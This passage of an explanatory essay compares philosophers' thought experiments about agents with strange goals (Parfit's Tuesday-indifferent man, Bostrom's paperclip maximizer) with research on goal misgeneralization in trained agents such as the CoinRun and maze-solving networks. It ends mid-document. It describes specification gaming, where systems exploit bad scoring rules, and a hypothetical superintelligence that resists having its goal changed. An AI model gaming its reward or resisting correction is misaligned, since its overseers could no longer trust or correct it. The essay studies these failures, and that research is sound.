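# Strange goals learned by AI systems, compared with philosophers' imagined agents

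## Imagined agents with strange ends and what they are meant to show

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal, or final end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental end is something it pursues only as a means. Philosophers have long explored this idea by inventing characters who reason well but want something bizarre. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error, has since produced real systems with odd pursuits that nobody chose for them. One game-playing program ran to the right-hand end of each level when its designers wanted it to collect a coin, and a chatbot developed a habit of mentioning goblins. These systems may be real examples of what the philosophers imagined, or they may be weak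 learners that learned the wrong thing. Deciding between these readings requires knowing in detail what the imagined agents are like and what their inventors wanted to prove with them.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The best known of these characters is a hedonist in the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, but he has what Parfit called Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares equally about all the parts of his future, except that he does not care at all about pains and pleasures on future Tuesdays. Once a Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

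Suppose it is Sunday, and a dentist offers this man two appointments. The one on Monday involves a mild pain, say of intensity 1, and the one on Tuesday involves agony, of intensity 10. An ordinary patient compares 1 with 10 and books Monday. The Tuesday-indifferent man does the same sum with the Tuesday entries struck out, so he compares 1 with 0 and books Tuesday. He would book it if the pain there were 1,000. On Monday evening he has no misgivings, because the agony still lies on a future Tuesday. Then the drilling starts, and the pain matters to him as much as it would to anyone. (Parfit's own example sets a painful operation on a Tuesday against a much less painful one on the Wednesday, but the arithmetic is the same.)

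Parfit rules out the possibility that the man has made a mistake. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, and he agrees that the person suffering on Tuesday will be just as much himself. He also knows that Tuesday is part of a conventional calendar and that its name is arbitrary. Nor is he choosing the worse pain as a means to something else, as someone might sensibly do for penance, to toughen himself, or because he expects suffering to bring wisdom. Parfit calls his indifference "a bare fact".

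Parfit built the case this carefully because he was arguing against followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who hold that a desire is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief or some other error of reasoning. The Tuesday man has made no such error. Parfit argued that his pattern of concern is still irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. If Parfit is right, Hume's followers are wrong. The philosopher Richard Chappell made the complaint in slightly different terms in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), calling the preference ad hoc and faulting it for failing to treat like cases alike.

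Parfit did not think that every odd desire is irrational. He found nothing to criticise in people who love cold showers, or in people who cannot bear the squeak of chalk but put up with very similar squeaks. He even defended a whim he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a wish that there should be parsley on the moon. He thought people were irrational when they drew an arbitrary line through pains that are equally bad, or pleasures that are equally good. Another of his examples is a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later, so he knowingly chooses three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks eleven months from now. A third is a "Within-a-Mile" altruist, who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but will not help those a mile and a quarter away.

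These two examples also answer the objection that the Tuesday case is too bizarre to judge. Many real people care less about the distant future or about distant strangers. The imagined men have cruder versions of the same attitudes, in which concern drops suddenly instead of declining gradually. Such a concern can be called *gerrymandered*, after electoral districts whose borders follow no natural feature, because its boundary corresponds to no difference that seems to matter.

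Parfit returned to the subject in *On What Matters* (2011) with what he called the Agony Argument, which does not depend on days of the week. As David Sobel presents it in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, the argument is that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, that theories deriving all reasons from a person's attitudes cannot account for this reason, and that those theories are therefore false. Sobel accepts the first premise, and the dispute is over the second.

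### Hume's finger and Gibbard's Caligula

Hume gave a more extreme example in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He held that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that a preference is neither true nor false, so reason alone cannot show that a preference is wrong. He thought the same of imprudence. Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) quotes his remark that it is no more contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". Both philosophers used people with strange preferences, but Hume expected readers to conclude that reason has no authority over ends, while Parfit relied on their feeling that something has gone wrong with the Tuesday man to show that it does.

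In a 1999 discussion of Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher who derives moral obligations from what a consistent agent must value, Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula. Gibbard's version of the Roman emperor, who was notorious for cruelty, wants other people to suffer, and his beliefs and aims are fully consistent. If such a man is conceivable, consistency does not lead everyone to decency. Philosophers have since used the example to argue against constructivism, the family of views on which a person's reasons follow from that person's own value judgements, because constructivists seem bound to say that a coherent Caligula has good reason to torture people.

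### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street, who holds a constructivist view of this sort, addressed the challenge in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, imagines them in full detail, and asks whether they still look irrational. According to a reader's comment under the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), she responds to the Caligula case by separating moral reasons from reasons overall, so intuitions about what is morally permitted may not settle what someone like him has most reason to do.

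*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) sets out two readings of Parfit's Tuesday man that Street distinguishes, and rejects both as tests of the case. On the first, the man's preferences flip at midnight. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's agony, so he schedules the pain for then. When Tuesday comes, he bitterly regrets this and tries to get out of it, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Chappell worries that readers who recoil from this may be reacting to something other than the arbitrary preference, such as the wrong of making someone suffer against his will. Still, this reading is the closest to Parfit's text, where the man cares normally throughout each Tuesday about what is happening to him.

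Alternatively, the man's preferences stay fixed, and he is as indifferent to Tuesday's pain on the day as he was beforehand. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that a quirk of evolution gave him a regular cycle. On Tuesdays he feels the detachment from pain that one might attribute to a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he notices the pain but stays calm. Described this way, he seems less foolish for booking his operations on Tuesdays, because he hardly suffers from them in the ordinary sense.

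Chappell replies that Indy does not have the strange preference Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no clock or calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before any belief about the date. He is responding to a difference in how pain feels that merely happens to coincide with a day of the week. To isolate Parfit's preference, Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preferences refer to Tuesday *as Tuesday*. If this man wrongly believes that today is Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as ever.

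Chappell then offers a choice meant to separate the two characters. An experience machine, which can produce any experience, will give the subject either intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The truly Tuesday-indifferent man, by definition, takes the intense suffering. If Indy takes the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he takes the intense suffering, he no longer seems sensible.

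I think this succeeds against Indy as an interpretation and leaves the larger quarrel where it was.

Chappell finally appeals to the intuition that the pure Tuesday man seems as irrational as ever. A determined constructivist can reply that the man's attitudes are coherent and that he has reason to choose the agony. But neither side doubts that such a man could exist, or that he could plan his week competently.

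### The paperclip maximizer and three versions of orthogonality

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early discussion of machines far more capable than people, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is a warning to designers that artificial minds need not share human motives, and that well-meaning programmers could create such a machine through a serious mistake in its goal system.

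Nearly a decade later Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named the orthogonality thesis and used the Tuesday man to defend it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which the Tuesday man could have in full. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational in some richer sense, as Parfit believed, because a machine's power to affect the world depends on its skill at planning and not on whether philosophers would call its goals reasonable. Parfit invented the character to show that some desires are irrational, and Bostrom's use of him is compatible with that, since it is meant to show that such desires can go together with great intelligence.

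The name "orthogonality" now covers several claims of different strength, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The weakest claim is that such agents are possible. Bostrom makes this claim when he writes that they "could in principle" exist, and he allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

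A stronger claim is that agents with strange ends are no harder to build than others of equal ability. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at the job, and its reasoning would need no distortion or blind spot to keep it pursuing them. The claim would be false if a paperclip-maker had to be less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. The difficulty of the goal itself does not count against the thesis, since some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once, are impossible for any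 agent.

The third claim, that the agents people actually build are likely to have strange ends, does not follow from either of the others. Bostrom notes that even if almost any goal can logically be paired with any level of intelligence, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He goes further in places, writing that it would be easier to create a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with humanlike values. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* also goes beyond logical possibility, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, but this is still a claim about what builders could do. A critic can accept it and still maintain that moral sensitivity tends to develop along with general intelligence, so that capable systems would usually turn out decent.

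The three claims need different evidence. A coherent description of one agent does much to show that such an agent is possible, which is why thought experiments have been so prominent in this debate. They are much less useful for judging what is likely, because that depends on how people build AI systems and what goals that process tends to produce.

### Four conditions

The philosophers' descriptions imply four conditions that a real system would have to meet to count as the kind of case they imagined.

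1. The agent is competent and informed. It plans well, and its odd choices do not come from ignorance or confusion.
2. It wants the thing for itself. The Tuesday man is not doing penance, and the paperclip maximizer is not trying to please a customer.
3. Its goal has a gerrymandered boundary, as when a pain counts on Monday and stops counting on Tuesday.
4. It would keep the preference on reflection. Parfit adds this explicitly for Proximus, an imaginary man biased towards the near future: unlike Hume, who admitted that he might regret this "natural infirmity", Proximus has no regrets. Gibbard's word "coherent" covers similar ground, and Bostrom's machine resists having its goal altered.

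Only the Tuesday man and his close relatives clearly meet all four conditions, and even he meets the last only if his preference is fixed. On the midnight-flip reading, he changes his mind every week. Caligula's goal is monstrous, but its boundary follows the real difference between suffering and its absence. Hume's man has an ordinary reason to protect his finger, but it is shocking that he would rather see the world destroyed than have it scratched. Paperclips are a distinct sort of object, though it is hard to see why anyone would value them above staples. "Strange" can thus mean cruel, disproportionate, trivial or gerrymandered, and a real system might be strange in only one of these ways.

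The conditions are also hard to apply to real systems. A philosopher can stipulate that an imagined agent meets them, as Parfit does when he writes that the man has no false beliefs. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a trained program believes or would endorse, and for some of the conditions it is not obvious what the experiment would be.

### How a trained system comes to pursue something

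A program that plays a video game has a rule that determines which button it presses next, based on what is on the screen. Researchers call this rule the *policy*. It is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A chatbot's policy determines the next piece of text, based on the conversation so far.

*Training* is the process of adjusting those numbers. The form that matters most here is reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this. The policy acts, often badly at first, and a scoring rule the designers chose returns a number, the *reward*. An algorithm then changes the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations and actions that led to low reward become less likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. Commercial chatbots first learn to predict text, then go through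 a stage of this kind in which the reward is based on human judgements of their answers.

Reward is a number that training uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. The word is misleading because it suggests a treat that the system receives and enjoys. After training ends, the system can keep acting without any reward, and whatever it then pursues comes from its training.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung finds an analogue of the orthogonality thesis in training by reward. With some exceptions, such as rewards that come too rarely to learn from, a system can become excellent at maximising almost any reward, even one as simple as a game score. Dung suggests that the reward seems to determine the system's final goal, in a thin sense of "goal" where ascribing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour.

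The designers can want one thing, the reward can measure another, and the policy can learn a third. The *intended objective* is what the designers want. A *proxy* is anything that correlated with the intended objective, or with reward, during training but can diverge from it later. This divergence can happen in two places, and researchers have a name for each.

In *specification gaming*, the reward does not match the objective the designers intended. The policy learns to earn a high reward, but because the designers wrote a bad scoring rule, it does so in a way they did not want. Dung's examples are game-playing systems that find an exploit and collect points without playing the game as intended.

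In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct but the policy learns a different goal. The program that ran past the coin is the standard example. Its designers wanted it to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the program could still run and jump skilfully, but it used those skills to go right.

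One can usually tell a faulty reward from a learned proxy by checking how the odd behaviour would score under the training reward. If it scores well, the reward is at fault. If it scores badly, in a situation that training did not cover, the policy has learned a proxy. The method resembles Chappell's treatment of Indy, for whom Tuesday and painlessness had always coincided until someone offered him a choice that separated them. It also limits Dung's suggestion, because the reward alone cannot determine a system's goal if it fitted two different goals equally well, though it may do so for a system that games its score.

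## The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to test how well game-playing programs cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin earns any reward. A generator makes each level from a number, so researchers can create as many new levels as they like.

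In all those levels, getting the coin meant reaching the right-hand end, and vice versa. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this coincidence to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally for the first time. Writers on AI safety had discussed the possibility since at least 2016, but had no example from a trained system.

The experiment used a later version of the game, in which reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The network received the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames. For the test, they changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random spot that the character could reach.

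The network still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It received a reward only if the character happened to bump into the coin on the way. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

### Right, wall or coin

The program ran right, though it is easy to misremember it as obsessed with coins. Even that description needed support, because the coin had always sat beside a tall wall and the network might have learned to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues could check this because their training method gives the network two outputs. The *actor* is the policy and chooses the next move. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses that estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. If the critic had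 learned that coins bring reward, its estimate should rise when a coin comes into view.

The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the screen most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they said the coin might have mattered somewhat.

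Langosco and colleagues then replaced the end wall with one that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same proxy would have stopped there or turned back. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". So even a critic with the correct goal would not guarantee an actor with the correct goal.

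### Why training settled on the wrong goal

The failure was easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and raising that share helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that did have memory. Their standard agent also ran to the end of the level. When they let coins appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins throughout the level, including places where it had never encountered one.

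So the coin at the far right was essential to the result. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that they think any such failure requires:

1. The training levels must vary enough for the system to learn general skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that are useless elsewhere.
2. There must be a proxy for the intended objective, and the new environment must separate the two.

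Both conditions are easy to meet, since most realistic tasks need varied training and are full of proxies. But they are not sufficient, because a network that satisfies both might still learn to get the coin. Which goal it learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well.

The researchers expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy is easier to learn. It may be easier because it relies on simpler features or because it is *denser*, meaning that it provides feedback more often. "Go right" plausibly has both advantages in CoinRun, where every step to the right is progress and the coin comes only once, at the end. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food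 and love. These expectations don't amount to a method for predicting which goal a system will learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own account, which shows that training could produce either goal but not which one it will produce.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the second condition more formally. Suppose that two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, but that somewhere outside training any policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. If the training method guarantees only a capable agent that does as well as possible in training, it may produce an agent with the second goal. The proof describes an agent that pursues the second goal skilfully everywhere and has an accurate model of its surroundings. Because this agent behaves perfectly in training, nothing in the training can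 rule it out.

CoinRun with a fixed coin fits this description closely, but the two goals do not have to agree perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the proxy and the true goal diverge on a small share of training levels, α. If rewards are scaled so that the most a policy can earn on a level is 1, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than the allowed shortfall, ε, the proxy-following policy counts as good enough, and training may end there.

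This makes the 2% result look rather surprising. Training corrected the goal even though an agent that always ran right would have lost less than 2% of the available reward, since it would have hit some of the moved coins by accident.

That sensitivity varies between tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran similar tests in three simple maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the proxy from the goal. With standard training, 1% was enough to produce the intended behaviour in one game, but agents in the other two kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%. The 2% figure is thus specific to CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller nonzero shares.

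A different training objective can make better use of rare levels. A policy's *regret* on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy earns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method in which an adversary searches for the levels with the highest regret and the policy trains on them. If a policy ignores the true goal, the adversary should find the levels where this loses the most reward and present them repeatedly. The researchers proved that an ideal version of the method prevents goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. In their experiments, existing versions usually did better than standard training but still failed when the revealing levels were too rare, and one version did worse than standard training in the most complex game.

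### Agents and devices

The word "goal" needs a definition, because a system can reliably reach an outcome without pursuing it. A falling stone reliably reaches the ground, for example, but nobody needs to suppose that it is pursuing the ground. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that separates a system with the wrong goal from one that has broken down, and they took one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

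The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, or we can treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would be reasonable for it to do given them. Physics works better for a stone, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why it falls along a parabola. For a network that plays the board game Go, the second approach works better, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the network's mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers. Neither approach is clearly better for a thermostat, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

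Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if it is best described as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if it is best described as acting to achieve a goal. They judge which description is better from the system's *trajectory*, the record of what it observed and did.

The first step is to take a large collection of possible devices and give each one a prior weight. For each device, one calculates how probable the observed trajectory would be if that device had produced it. The weighted average of these probabilities is the *device mixture*, D.

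The second step does the same for goals. For each possible goal, we calculate how probable the trajectory would be if it came from a system that pursued that goal competently, with occasional mistakes. The weighted average of these probabilities is the *agent mixture*, A.

Finally, one gives the two hypotheses equal odds at the start and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

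P(agent | trajectory) = A / (A + D)

For example, suppose something on a 20-by-20 grid makes ten moves, all along a shortest path to a certain square. If it were heading for that square and chose each of these moves with probability 0.9, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 0.35. There are 400 squares it might have been heading for, so this goal contributes roughly 0.35/400, or 0.0009, to A. If the device descriptions do no better than guessing among four directions, they give the sequence a probability of about one in a million. The goal explanation therefore makes the sequence roughly 900 times as probable, even after dividing by 400 to account for all the squares it might have picked.

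Langosco and colleagues say a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and A is on average greater than D for its trajectories there. The same calculation indicates which goal the policy seems to be pursuing, because some goals make the trajectory much more probable than others do.

They tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of trajectory.

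| Trajectory | How the character moves | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Wanders at random until it happens to meet a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

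The formula sorts the cases as intended. The character that goes to the wrong place counts as an agent just as clearly as the one that goes to the right place, while the odds are about 14 to 1 that the wanderer is a device. However, the researchers scripted all four trajectories rather than taking them from a trained network, and they designed the second to match what they had seen when trained agents went to the wrong place in mazes. The test therefore shows that the formula can separate clear examples of each kind, but not where the CoinRun network would fall. The researchers also concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

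The CoinRun network might not come out as an agent by a wide margin. "Go right, and jump when something is in the way" is a fairly short rule, so the network may be closer to the thermostat than to the Go player. The answer would depend on which devices and goals went into the mixtures and how much weight each received. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that no measure of goal-directedness is objective because each one measures only how well a formal model fits a system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a smaller gap, which is that the definition requires low reward without specifying how low.

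These objections weaken any claim that the network *really* had a goal. They matter less for the distinction the experiment depended on, between a program that runs skilfully to the wrong place and one that falls into the lava.

### Whether the agent registered the coin

The agents-and-devices calculation uses only behaviour, so a program that detects the coin and passes it by gets the same score as one that never detects it, provided they make the same moves. Only the first program could resemble Parfit's Tuesday man, who knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more. The first of the four conditions requires an agent to be both competent and informed, so it matters which kind of program the CoinRun agent was.

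One test is whether the coin attracted the agent at all. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The researchers thought the difference of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

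The baseline was a much less skilled player, so this comparison does not separate interest in the coin from general skill. Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner control by testing the same trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. Its rewards were nearly identical. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their standard agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, but the effect was small. The coin therefore had at most a weak influence on these agents.

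An agent can detect something without being drawn to it, though, so the next step is to look inside the network. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, as part of a different project. They wanted a standard CoinRun agent to hand control to an expert program in unfamiliar situations, and they first used the agent's uncertainty about its next move as the signal. A coin in the middle of a level was the most unfamiliar thing in the game, but it rarely triggered a request for help. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin.

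To see why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to call the expert. One received the raw screen image. It called for help in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. The other received only the activity in the agent's next-to-last layer, just before the network chooses a move. It called for help in 6.1% of time steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It seemed to respond to ledges, which were useful because many coins lay on them. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state appears not to represent the coin at all.

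That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The second program learned whatever helped it earn reward, and it might have settled on ledges even if a faint trace of the coin was available. Other evidence suggests that CoinRun networks can detect coins. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network trained on the original game and found a feature in one of its middle layers that responded strongly to coins. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network mistook it for a coin, and its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. On levels with moved coins, the same network also ignored the coin and ran right, although those levels differed in some visual details from its training levels.

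The two findings can both be true. A middle layer may pick out coin-like patterns while the later layers, which determine the moves, discard most of that information. The information would have been nearly useless in training, because every level ended with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which the network's estimate of success should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and its estimates in training would be the same. This explanation is only a guess, because it combines results from separately trained networks, and the one Hilton and colleagues studied had about ten times as much training as the agent in the original experiment.

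Such networks could learn the missing information. The agents that trained with 2% of the coins moved learned to find coins, and a standard agent could learn to do so afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues used their method to derive two candidate rewards from images of the new levels, had a person choose the right one, and trained the agent on it for another 100,000 time steps, compared with the original 200 million. The agent then collected 71.70% of the coins. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning lets it do the task well. By that definition, the standard agent may well have been capable of collecting coins, though this is different from having registered the coin while running past it.

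The CoinRun agent only partly meets the first condition. It was competent, since the network that Hilton and colleagues studied failed only about one level in 200 when the coin was in its usual place. But there is little sign that information about the coin reached the part of the network that chose its moves, and nothing in its training had shown that the coin mattered apart from the end of the level. Parfit's man compares two pains and disregards the worse one because of its date, whereas the CoinRun agent is more like a patient who books the painful Tuesday appointment because the dentist never mentioned the pain.

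## Maze agents that preferred a corner or hoarded keys

In the same set of experiments as the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but the researchers always put it in the upper right-hand corner during training. When they later moved it to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The CoinRun agent may never have registered the coin it ran past, but that explanation is less plausible here, because the maze agent's network keeps track of the cheese the mouse sometimes passes by.

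When the cheese was always in one square, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward. To weaken this link, the researchers trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region at the upper right, which was larger for some agents than for others. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but some tendency to go to the corner persisted until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because a mouse that reaches the corner of a large region gets no reward until it finds the cheese.

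Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of one of these agents. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares. The agent's policy is a network with 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier frames, but each frame shows the whole maze, including the cheese.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

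The mouse starts at the lower left. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. In others, the routes to the cheese and the corner overlap at first, then fork at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They ran the agent through 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 with a decision square and with cheese outside the five-by-five block where it was placed in training.

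Although this agent is an example of going to the wrong place, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In some of the others, it ended up at neither the cheese nor the corner.

Its choices were not random either. Mini and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts from a few measurements whether the mouse will get the cheese. Three distances proved useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand square
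- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, ignoring walls.

The longer any of these three distances was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. A model using all three correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes that were not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. That reduces the number of errors by a little under two-fifths.

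Most of this improvement depends on the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Those two are closely correlated, so each can largely replace the other. Mini and colleagues think that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the agent to pursue it, even when a wall makes the walk long, but the evidence for this is weaker. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe the same work in an earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In the discussion below the post, they mention that the straight-line distance from the fork did not always help when they repeated the analysis on a second batch of mazes.

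Two mazes from that post show the corner's influence. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to pick up cheese that lies near the corner. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner and only two squares out of the way, and the mouse leaves it. An agent that simply wanted cheese and disliked delay would make the two-square detour more readily than the four-square one. The reward for the cheese was the same in every maze, so the scoring rule did not make cheese near the corner more valuable.

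### How the network represents the cheese

About halfway through its computation, the network's state is 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. Researchers call each grid a *channel* and each number an *activation*. A position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. Mini and colleagues watched the channels while they moved the cheese and found eleven in which a patch of positive numbers moved with it. Channel 55, which they studied most, has positive numbers where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

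A pattern can track the cheese's location without affecting what the mouse does. To test whether these channels influenced the mouse's behavior, the researchers used a method called *resampling*.

1. Run the network on one maze and pause halfway.
2. Replace the numbers in the eleven channels with those that the network computes for a different maze.
3. Let the computation finish, and check whether the likeliest move at the fork has changed.

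If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping in numbers from a maze with different walls should not change the move when the cheese is in the same place, but often should when it is somewhere else. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

The 11% should have been close to zero, so the channels probably carry some other information too. The researchers got a weaker result when they averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the eleven cheese channels, the average change was 1.26% when the borrowed numbers came from mazes with the cheese in random places and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. So the cheese channels had more influence than the others even when the cheese had not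 moved. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have happened to pick channels with large effects in general. They also point out that an average over the whole maze can hide a big change at a single fork.

They then gave the network a false cheese position by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This took no retraining because the rest of the network used the altered value as it would have used a real one.

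This control was only partial. The researchers had chosen the value 5.5 by trying various strengths on one maze, and the edit worked best for targets near the route from the start to the top right corner. In the discussion of the blog post, one of the team guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

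The paper's more careful measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the direct path to a target square, which keeps long paths from scoring badly merely for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.65, the mouse will walk the whole path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it can make a wrong move and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of using the cheese's position that the researchers had not found.

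The maze network represents where the cheese is, and that information affects its moves. Failure to detect the cheese is therefore not a good explanation for why the mouse goes to the corner instead. In CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh and colleagues found that the agent's late layers seemed to contain no trace of the coin.

### Whether the mouse wants the corner

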